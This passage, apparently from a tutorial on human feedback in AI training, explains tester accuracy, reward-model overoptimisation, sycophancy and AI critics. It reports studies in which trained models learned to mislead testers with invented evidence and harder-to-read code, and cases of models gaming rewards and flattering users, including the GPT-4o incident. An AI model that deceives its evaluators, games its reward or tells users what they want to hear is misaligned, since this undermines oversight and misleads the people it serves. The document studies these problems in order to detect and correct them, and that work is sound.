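If they agree 73% of the time, then

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.84

Each tester is right about 84% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because testers who are right only 16% of the time would agree just as often. Choosing 0.84 assumes that the testers do better than chance, which agreement rates alone can't confirm.

A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

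p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.59 + 0.34 = 0.93

The same calculation for a majority of five gives 0.97.

Stiennon's team tried voting on the comparisons that enough testers had judged. The most common choice among three testers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single tester. This gain is smaller than the rise from 84% to 93% because the researchers are fallible too. If each researcher is right 84% of the time, as their 73% agreement with one another implies, even a perfect panel would match a researcher only 84% of the time. The formula predicts about 78% for votes among three independent testers who each match a researcher 72% of the time, which is close to the observed 77%.

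Both teams nevertheless collected only one judgement for most comparisons. With 3,000 judgements, a team can label 3,000 comparisons at 84% accuracy, or 1,000 at 93% by taking a majority vote of three on each. A reward model averages over many comparisons as it learns, so it can tolerate some wrong labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that even labels in which testers had little confidence improved the reward model, and that leaving out testers with lower agreement didn't help. Extra votes are more useful in a test set, where each wrong label directly distorts the result.

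The 84% is also a benchmark for reward models. A reward model that always picked the right answer would match a single tester's choice only 84% of the time, because testers make mistakes. When Ouyang's team trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their testers, the models predicted those testers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining testers' choices 69.6%.

### Errors that testers share

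The voting formula assumes that one tester's mistake makes another's no more likely. In practice, the same misleading answer may fool most testers. Suppose 10 out of 100 questions contain a trap. Each tester is right 90% of the time on the ordinary questions and 30% of the time on the traps, which again averages 84%.

| Questions | One tester | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
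| 90 ordinary questions | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 traps | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| All 100 | 84% | 90% | 91% |

Voting makes the result worse on the traps. A very large panel would get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trap wrong, so about 90% of its answers would be correct. Shared errors also raise agreement. These testers would agree 80% of the time, and anyone who put that figure into the formula would conclude that each tester was right 88% of the time.

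Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that confident wording is such a trap. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In some runs, they gave the model an instruction, hidden from the testers, to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if it knew the topic well. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The results exclude cases where the model refused to answer.

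| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every mark was correct, the crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary outputs and about one in eleven in the assertive ones. They also found the cautious outputs the least accurate, while the researchers found them the most accurate. Anyone using the crowdworkers' marks to choose between the cautious and assertive versions would have chosen the assertive one, which the researchers thought had twice as many errors.

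The researchers sampled only about 60 outputs per instruction, so their rates have standard errors of around five percentage points. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing, and independent fact-checkers would have been a better reference.

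Voting may have hidden some errors that crowdworkers noticed. In the team's first experiment, four people marked each output and only the most common mark counted. The second had a similar design. If each tester notices 30% of errors, a majority of three will register only 22% of them, but at least one tester will notice 66%. A project to find factual errors can therefore send an expert every output that any tester flags. If each tester also wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, the expert will have to read about 14% of the sound outputs too.

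### Overall scores, length and style

Hosking's team asked another group to score the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the supplied text lowered it much less. An overall score can therefore be high despite a serious mistake, even when other testers have marked it. More assertive outputs also got higher scores (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive, but training on such scores could favour confident wording either way.

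One fault can also make testers more likely to report others. Some pairs contained an output that the model wrote for a different request. Testers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. The instructions told testers to judge each fault separately.

When testers looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores correlated more strongly with those errors. A team that cares about factual accuracy can therefore ask about facts first, as long as it remembers that the scores will then partly reflect its choice of questions.

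People in the same experiments preferred longer outputs until repetition became a problem. In the work on summaries, differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's gain from training on testers' choices instead of only imitating human summaries. A longer summary can cover more of the original, so some of that preference may be reasonable. To check how much a result depends on length, a project can recalculate it using only pairs of similar length. If one model wins 65% of all comparisons but 52% of the similar-length ones, most of its lead is associated with longer outputs, and the project has to decide whether users want the extra length.

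### Time, pay, expertise and training

Inattention does not explain the errors that Hosking's crowdworkers missed. When one output in a pair answered a different request, they scored it lower more than 97% of the time. But checking an answer's facts takes much longer than the few seconds needed to notice that it is about the wrong subject.

The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs for errors, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the request and both outputs, look for seven kinds of fault in each, and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Paying per pair rewards people for skipping the fact-checking. The researchers did not vary the pay or the time, so we can't tell from their results how many more errors the same people would have found in ten minutes. Stiennon's team paid by the hour regardless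 of how much work people completed, which removes that incentive, although it also required a minimum speed during training.

Experts can still make the same errors as one another. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked seven computer science graduate students who worked with language models to read a model's written reasoning about harmful requests. The students then predicted whether its final answer would be safe, such as a refusal, or unsafe. An automatic judge had already classified the actual answers, so the study could measure the students' accuracy. The reasoning was often misleading. In one case, the model wrote that a request was illegal and should get no answer, then gave the instructions anyway.

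The students who first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none. In interviews, the students described relying on features that had nothing to do with safety, such as the length of the reasoning and its transition words. One estimated that studying all the examples properly would have taken 20 hours. A simple statistical classifier trained on the model's internal activity for the same 100 examples did better than either group. With seven people and 60 test cases, the difference between the two groups may not be reliable, but it is a good reason to check whether training helps before assuming that it does.

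During their paid training, Stiennon's testers learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. They also wrote down what they thought a summary meant before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first. The researchers' explanations may have made this training more useful than the graduate students' examples, although nobody has compared the two methods directly.

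### Expert tasks and long agent runs

As with Uesato's testers, agreement rates can look better than they are when most verdicts are the same. In the *PrivacyAlign* study of messages written by AI assistants, Tamber and colleagues found that two people agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a message left out something relevant. But people marked omissions in only 16.5% of messages, so two people answering at random at that rate would both say "yes" or both say "no" with probability

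0.165² + 0.835² = 0.72

A measure called Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the greatest possible improvement:

κ = (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.12

People agreed only slightly more often, 78.4% of the time, on whether a message leaked private information, but kappa was 0.56 because chance agreement was close to 50%. Tamber and colleagues argue that kappa for omissions is low mainly because omissions are rare, and that the majority verdict matched their own reference labels better than one would expect from that kappa. The raw rate and kappa are more informative together than either is alone.

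Omissions were also hard to judge because the testers had less information than the assistant. The assistant had searched emails, calendars and other records before writing, but the testers saw only a short account of the situation, the user's instruction and the two finished messages. They could usually identify an omission only when the other message contained the missing information. If both messages left it out, adding testers would not have helped, because none of them could see it.

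On the long computer tasks in *OSReward*, by contrast, annotators saw the whole run, yet they still disagreed on most of the hardest tasks. *OSReward* and *LSR-Ben* both dropped cases that people couldn't settle. This makes a better answer key, but the remaining cases are easier than the ones testers meet at work. Agreement measured on them will overstate how reliable testers are in practice, so it makes sense to record independent verdicts before any discussion and report how many cases were dropped.

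### Disagreement that is not error

Testers can also disagree without either being wrong, because people differ in what they value and need. One tester may find a message to an employer mentioning an employee's illness helpful while another finds it intrusive, and concentrating harder won't make them agree.

Annotators who apply personal standards should each show a distinct pattern in their labels, which random slips should not produce. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such patterns in the work of four annotators who had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.31 to 0.41, and their habits differed. For example, one chose "neither" most often, and another chose "contradicts" most often.

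The researchers then trained a classifier to identify an annotator from their verdicts and written explanations. Given one annotation, it identified the right person 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it succeeded 96% of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from writing style, because features such as the length of an explanation were enough to identify the annotator 50% of the time. An annotator's consistent habit can also be a mistake, for example if they have misread the definition of "contradicts". But the differences between annotators are not just noise, so the majority verdict can depend on who is in the pool.

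InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues write that no system can match everyone's preferences. They suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, whereas a simple majority vote would let others outvote them.

### What the testers' role implies for votes

Whether to average out testers' disagreements depends on the testers' role. Coyne describes three roles, in which testers extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence or exercise authority. Each role leads to different ways of choosing testers, checking their work and combining their votes. The table has two rows for evidence because it may concern a fact or a community's opinion.

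| Role | Whom to choose | How to check their work | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Measure agreement between them | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's view | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement with each other or the designers | Keep the share of votes on each side |
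| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement with each other or the designers | Choose a rule that can be defended as fair |

Suppose six of ten testers call a joke offensive. If the question is what the designers would say, the recorded answer is "offensive". If the question is what the community thinks, the answer is 60%, and rounding it up to "offensive" throws away the finding. The difference carries over into training. With a target of 60%, the loss for a predicted probability P is

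−(0.6 × ln P + 0.4 × ln(1 − P))

which is lowest at P = 0.6. With "offensive" as the target, the loss is −ln P, and training keeps pushing the prediction towards 100%.

A majority vote on a factual question is useful because it is likely to be correct. If the testers have authority as representatives, a majority vote may still be appropriate as a way to settle a dispute that has no correct answer. People on the losing side have more reason to accept the result if they win on other questions. Coyne notes that a minority that always loses has a stronger complaint, and that weighting votes by group may then be fairer.

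One project can need all of these roles. Coyne would leave an assistant's tone of voice to its designers, treat a medicine dose as a question of fact, and consult a community's standards to decide whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable. He would have a representative group decide whether an assistant should take a stance on a disputed election. He recommends separate processes for these questions, but admits that somebody must still decide how much each result counts when the results conflict.

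Mixing the roles can also mislead the public. InstructGPT's designers rejected many applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which made sense because they said openly that they were training the model on their own preferences. A developer that selected testers this way but presented the result as the public's choice would be shifting responsibility for its own decisions onto the testers.

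### Checks to run during a project

When a task has right answers, the most direct way to measure testers' accuracy is to mix outputs with known errors into their ordinary work. These errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones, since Hosking's crowdworkers passed an easy attention check but missed most factual mistakes. Some of the errors should appear in both cautious and assertive wording, and in both short and long answers, to measure how much style affects detection. The set also needs correct outputs, because otherwise testers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

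The results should show false passes and false alarms (sound outputs that a tester rejects) separately. Suppose testers accept 40 of 100 outputs with planted errors and reject 5 of 100 sound ones. Their accuracy is 77.5%, but a group that accepted 5 faulty outputs and rejected 40 sound ones would have the same accuracy and a very different effect on training. If 10% of the system's real outputs are faulty, the first group would judge 1,000 real outputs as follows.

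| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty outputs | 40 false passes | 60 |
| 900 sound outputs | 855 | 45 false alarms |

Accuracy has risen to 91.5%, although the testers are no better at finding errors. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would score 90%.

Planted errors cover only the faults that somebody thought to plant, so experts should also audit ordinary work. A project that rechecks only rejected outputs will find false alarms but never a false pass. It should instead draw random samples from both the accepted and the rejected outputs, and hide the testers' verdicts from the experts. In the example, 40 of the 895 accepted outputs are faulty, so an audit of 200 of them would find about nine. The experts need enough time to look things up. At least two should judge some of the same items, since Stiennon's researchers often disagreed with each other too.

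Giving testers the same items again after a few weeks helps separate carelessness from differences of opinion. Suppose a tester agrees with colleagues 73% of the time. If she also repeats her own earlier verdicts only 75% of the time, most of the disagreement is probably noise, and collecting more votes on each item will help. If she repeats them 95% of the time, she is applying a steady standard that differs from her colleagues'. Her written reasons may show that she has misread an instruction, which the project can correct, or that she values something the others don't.

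## When training teaches the model to win approval

Accuracy rates measure how well testers judge one particular set of outputs. Training then shifts the outputs toward whatever earns more approval. A weakness in the testers' judgment that lets through a modest number of errors at the start can let through many more later, even if the testers judge exactly as before.

### How a fixed weakness becomes a target

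Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Testers pass 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so they pass 570 + 120 = 690 answers, or 69%. Training then raises the share of wrong answers that pass to 54%. Testers now pass 570 + 216 = 786 answers, or about 79%, although the model still gets only 600 right.

The testers may be just as careful after training as they were before. Suppose they pass 60% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of obviously wrong ones both times.

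| Wrong answers | Number before | Passed before | Number after | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 160 | 96 | 352 | 211 |
| Obvious | 240 | 24 | 48 | 5 |
| All | 400 | 120 | 400 | 216 |

Only the mix of answers has changed. A plausible error passes six times as often as an obvious one, so training makes plausible errors more common. A right answer would pass even more often, but the model may be unable to find one, while it may be easy to make a wrong answer more convincing.

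In this invented example, anyone who assumed that testers still passed 30% of wrong answers would wrongly infer from the 79% approval rate that about 75% of the answers were right. After training, a tester's approval is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the share of accepted answers that are right has fallen from 83% to 73%.

Developers can show testers the most highly rewarded outputs to find out whether training is exploiting the testers' errors or the reward model's. If the testers dislike these outputs, new comparisons can correct the reward model. If they like outputs that are in fact bad, training is exploiting the testers' own errors.

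### A robot hand and copied sentences

The simulated robot hand of 2017 exploited the testers' own error. It was between the object and the camera, so it only looked as if it was grasping the object. The policy could learn this without any concept of a camera or an audience, because any movement that looked like a grasp on video could win comparisons.

A flat image gives little information about depth, so a larger panel of testers would probably have made the same mistake. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which let people estimate depth, and reports that this addressed the problem.

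The 2019 summarisers that mostly copied are a less clear-cut case, because copying made their summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version that learned from human-written summaries before it learned from testers' choices. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news articles, but its paraphrases were often inaccurate. The researchers judged 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 26 and 29 for the model that mostly copied. Testers preferred the copying model's summaries for 80% of posts and 74% of articles.

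Accuracy may justify that preference, but Ziegler and colleagues did not think it explained why testers also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They concluded that the testers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn.

One warning sign was that the researchers, when choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the testers only 46% of the time. Random choice would have given 25%. The final preference figures could not reveal the problem because they came from the same workforce that had supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation perilous because a model can do well by fitting the testers' habits.

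### When reward rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the reward model stopped being useful. They trained several policies against the same early reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Testers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries the testers liked less. Here the testers could see that the summaries were bad, so the problem was the reward model, which had been trained on a narrow range of summaries.

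The team found that its reward models were biased towards longer summaries. Testers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made a summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. A policy could therefore gain reward by including words that readers would prefer to cut.

The reward model was still a better target than ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. When the team picked summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched testers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from early models, but on summaries from models trained with human feedback it did no better than chance, at 50%.

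Plotting the whole rise and fall would take more judgements than most projects can buy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a model:

1. They took InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion weights, and treated its scores as the true reward.
2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher score as better.
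3. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the true reward.

They used reinforcement learning in some runs and *best-of-n* in others. In best-of-n, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite, without any change to the model's weights. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they averaged ln(new probability / old probability) over the new answers and took the square root, *d*. For best-of-n,

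d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The proxy's score kept rising as *d* grew, while the true reward followed

true reward = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

true reward = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Each method has its own values of both. The table shows an illustration for best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

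| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing from six, even though the winner among 22,000 would get a much higher proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training proxies on more comparisons led to a higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times didn't help.

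A project cannot work out from these curves how many comparisons to buy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

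The main limitation of the 2022 experiment is that its "true" judge was itself a model trained on testers' choices. The curves show how far a proxy departs from that judge, but not how far the judge departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the robot hand as an example of the error their experiment doesn't measure. If the judge had reproduced the testers' mistake about the hand, the "true" reward would have risen too.

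### Wrong answers that more people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the errors that human testers miss. They used two tasks with known answers and compared testers' verdicts on a model before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Testers could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Testers had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run their own test cases.

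Three to five people working without time limits had settled the answer key for the reading questions, and a program had to pass an average of 34 tests to count as correct.

The team tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. Testers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest official tests. This reward predicted a tester's verdict almost as well as another tester's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

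The 35 reading testers were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The ten programming testers were students who knew the language well. The team screened out careless candidates, paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell testers which version of the model produced each output.

| | Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | Programming |
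|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Rise in correctness | Barely any | Barely any | Barely any |
| Testers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-pass rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Testers with the first reading reward ended up doing worse than a coin flip, which would be wrong 50% of the time. The false-pass rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the difference between versions can't come from the later one failing on harder questions.

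Error rates rose for 71% of testers with the first reading reward, 76% with the second and 90% in programming, so a few unusually gullible people would not explain the result. The programming result comes from only ten people, so its statistical support is weaker (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading result).

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. It once backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which one tester cited as a reason to agree. The untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch.

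The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Testers who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One program passed every test its tester tried but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the tester tried.

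As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the answer keys instead. Correctness rose, and the false-pass rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain the rise in false passes.

### How much the time limits explain

Most people take about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the testers could not have checked an argument against all of it in the three minutes they had. They used the full time with both versions of the model. The time limit is very likely one reason they accepted over 40% of the untrained model's wrong answers.

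The three-minute limit can't explain the increase by itself, because it was the same before and after training. But a short limit may make persuasive wording more effective. Testers who don't have time to find the relevant paragraph and see that a quotation is misleading have to rely on how convincing the argument sounds.

The programming testers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain why they did worse. But many were probably close to the 600-second limit, and more time might have let them test more difficult cases.

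Giving people unlimited time to make the judgments used as training data does not guarantee a sound reward. The first reading reward model learned from such judgments, yet false passes still rose by 24 points.

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limits, so it's unclear how much of the effect would remain if testers had longer to check. A project could find out by having different testers judge the same outputs for three, ten and thirty minutes. If the gap between the versions disappears at thirty minutes, longer reviews would protect against the problem. If it remains, the testers need better information or more expertise. The models were also small, with about 7 billion weights, and the two tasks cover only some of what people use language models for.

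### Telling users what they want to hear

Sometimes the easiest way to win approval is to agree with the person who gives it. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. They repeated users' mistakes about who had written famous poems, even though they could name the right poet when asked. They often apologized for a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

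To see whether human choices encourage flattery, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict which answer people chose. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Flattery was therefore one of several small advantages, but training can reinforce a small advantage many times.

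The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with each one against answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, and a user who does might find agreement even more appealing.

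Optimising against Claude 2's reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, but increased others during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so testers' choices can't be its only cause.

Later work has separated the different behaviours called sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text largely didn't drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training showed this behaviour. When the objection named an alternative, most of the versions with further training gave up answers they had strongly favoured as often as ones they had barely favoured. Further training includes both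 imitating example answers and learning from comparisons, so the timing alone doesn't show which is responsible.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found that three proposed kinds of sycophancy produced very similar text but distinct patterns of activity inside the model. A single sycophancy score could therefore improve while one kind stays as common as before. Such scores may also not reflect what users notice. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found that it did not evaluate how people perceive the answers.

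### User votes in the GPT-4o update

For the GPT‑4o update it released on 25 April 2025, OpenAI included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes directly in the reward. The company considered the votes informative, explaining in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because someone may give it for a sound answer or for a pleasant one. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

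The release tests did not correct for this. Testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI. The trial with ordinary users measured much the same thing as the new reward (whether people liked the answers), so its favourable result was not an independent check. The expert testers' doubts, which OpenAI set aside, were better evidence about sycophancy.

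OpenAI's announced changes mostly concerned the decision to release a model. The journalist Carl Franzen reported that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (making things up) could now block a launch, and the company acknowledged that numbers alone are not always the best guide. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company's promise to make personal advice a more meaningful part of its safety work, because people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier. These changes make it easier to stop a flattering model before launch, but a thumbs-up still measures whether the user liked the response.

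### What the possible remedies can fix

Collecting new labels during training helped Ziegler's summarisers, as it had helped the Atari agents. Testers preferred a summariser trained this way to one trained only on labels for the starting model's output for 64% of posts and 65% of articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for posts. New labels made no difference for the simpler story styles.

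Gao and colleagues calculated the expected gain from repeatedly retraining the reward model. If a policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra true reward of β × d × ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.25, d = 2 and four stages, the gain is 0.69, added to the 1.65 predicted for a single stage. The calculation assumes α and β stay the same at every stage, which the team did not test.

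Fresh labels did not stop the summarisers from copying, however, because the testers liked the result.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model limits real improvement as well as exploitation of errors. In Gao's experiments, the penalty affected true reward in the same way as stopping training earlier. At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no higher true reward, so the proxy overstated their progress more. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

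Early stopping needs a measure of quality other than the reward, which may still be rising when quality peaks. Following the example of Stiennon's series of policies, a project can save versions of the policy at several distances from the starting model, have people compare their outputs, and keep the best version. But if the judges share the testers' weaknesses, they will choose a version trained past the point where quality peaked.

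Another option is to train several reward models on different samples of the data and use their average or lowest score. If three models score a strange answer 3.0, 2.8 and −1.0, using the lowest score removes the incentive to produce it. But if testers consistently favour confident wording, all three models will learn to reward it, and using the lowest score won't help. Gao and colleagues note that reward models correlate substantially with one another, which would reduce the protection even against errors that don't come from testers.

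Another option is to retrain a reward model on answers that it scored wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang report that policies trained with their repaired reward models kept their quality under three training methods.

Giving judges better information is the only one of these remedies that corrects the testers' own errors. Depth lines solved the problem of the robot hand, and answer keys greatly reduced the rise in false passes in Wen's experiments. Sharma and colleagues ran a comparable test on misconceptions, using a model they had instructed to agree with users. The model wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and a judge picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked an agreeable falsehood about 75% of the time, while an ideal judge that always preferred the truth still ended up with a falsehood about 25% of the time. So for many of these misconceptions,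 the reward model picked a falsehood even though a truthful answer was available.

Such information takes a lot of work to collect, so projects rely on quick judgements instead. AI critics may reduce that work. An automatic detector would reduce it further, but when Wen and colleagues tried one that uses a model's internal activity, it did little better than guessing on the programming model they had trained. The same method had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

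### Checking whether approval still means quality

To watch for this problem, a project can keep a set of questions that have reliable answers and are never used in training. After each round, testers judge outputs from the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which is which. Each tester should see a question only once, because the first output may give away what is wrong with the second.

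The project then compares the false-pass rates on questions that both versions got wrong. With 100 such questions, a rise from 30% to 48% is about 2.7 standard errors, so it would be unlikely to happen by chance. A rise to 35% could easily happen by chance, and detecting it reliably would take well over 1,000 questions.

For tasks without an answer key, an expert audit of accepted outputs from both versions can serve the same purpose. If approval has risen but the experts find more serious errors, the developers should stop training on those approvals until they know which errors the testers are missing.

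## Giving testers AI help

Finding the errors that testers miss takes more time than most projects can pay for. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked programmers to review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. The programmers typically had five years' experience and took about 50 minutes per piece, but still missed bugs. Language models now produce long proofs, entire programs and records of tasks with a hundred or more steps, and few testers get 50 minutes for any of them. Wen's testers had ten minutes per program and approved nearly half of the trained model's incorrect programs.

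AI can help a tester or replace one. An AI assistant supplies information, such as a list of possible errors, and the tester still decides, so its mistakes affect training only if the tester accepts them. An AI judge gives the verdict itself, perhaps without anyone reading the output, and its mistakes go directly into the training data.

### Criticism from a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, using human-written criticisms as examples. They then asked testers to find as many faults as they could in other summaries. Some testers worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

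With help, testers found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries with help and 54% without it. But testers could also have listed more faults by accepting every suggestion, so the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Testers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when testers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the rest.

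The models also seemed to leave information out of their criticism. They could sometimes classify a summary as flawed without describing the flaw, which leaves a tester with no explanation to check. The gap between detecting flaws and describing them did not clearly shrink in larger models.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese's team at OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family:

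1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. Models wrote critiques of the altered code. Each critique quoted passages and commented on them, much like step labels with reasons attached.
3. The contractors compared three of these critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it included the inserted bug and whether it invented a problem.
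4. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it.
5. For each new piece of code, a search program generated 28 critiques and chose one.

Inserting the bugs made the third step more reliable. When contractors had no description of what was wrong with the code, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. A known bug gave them something definite to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic evaluations.

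The search program chose the critique with the highest value of

r + m × h

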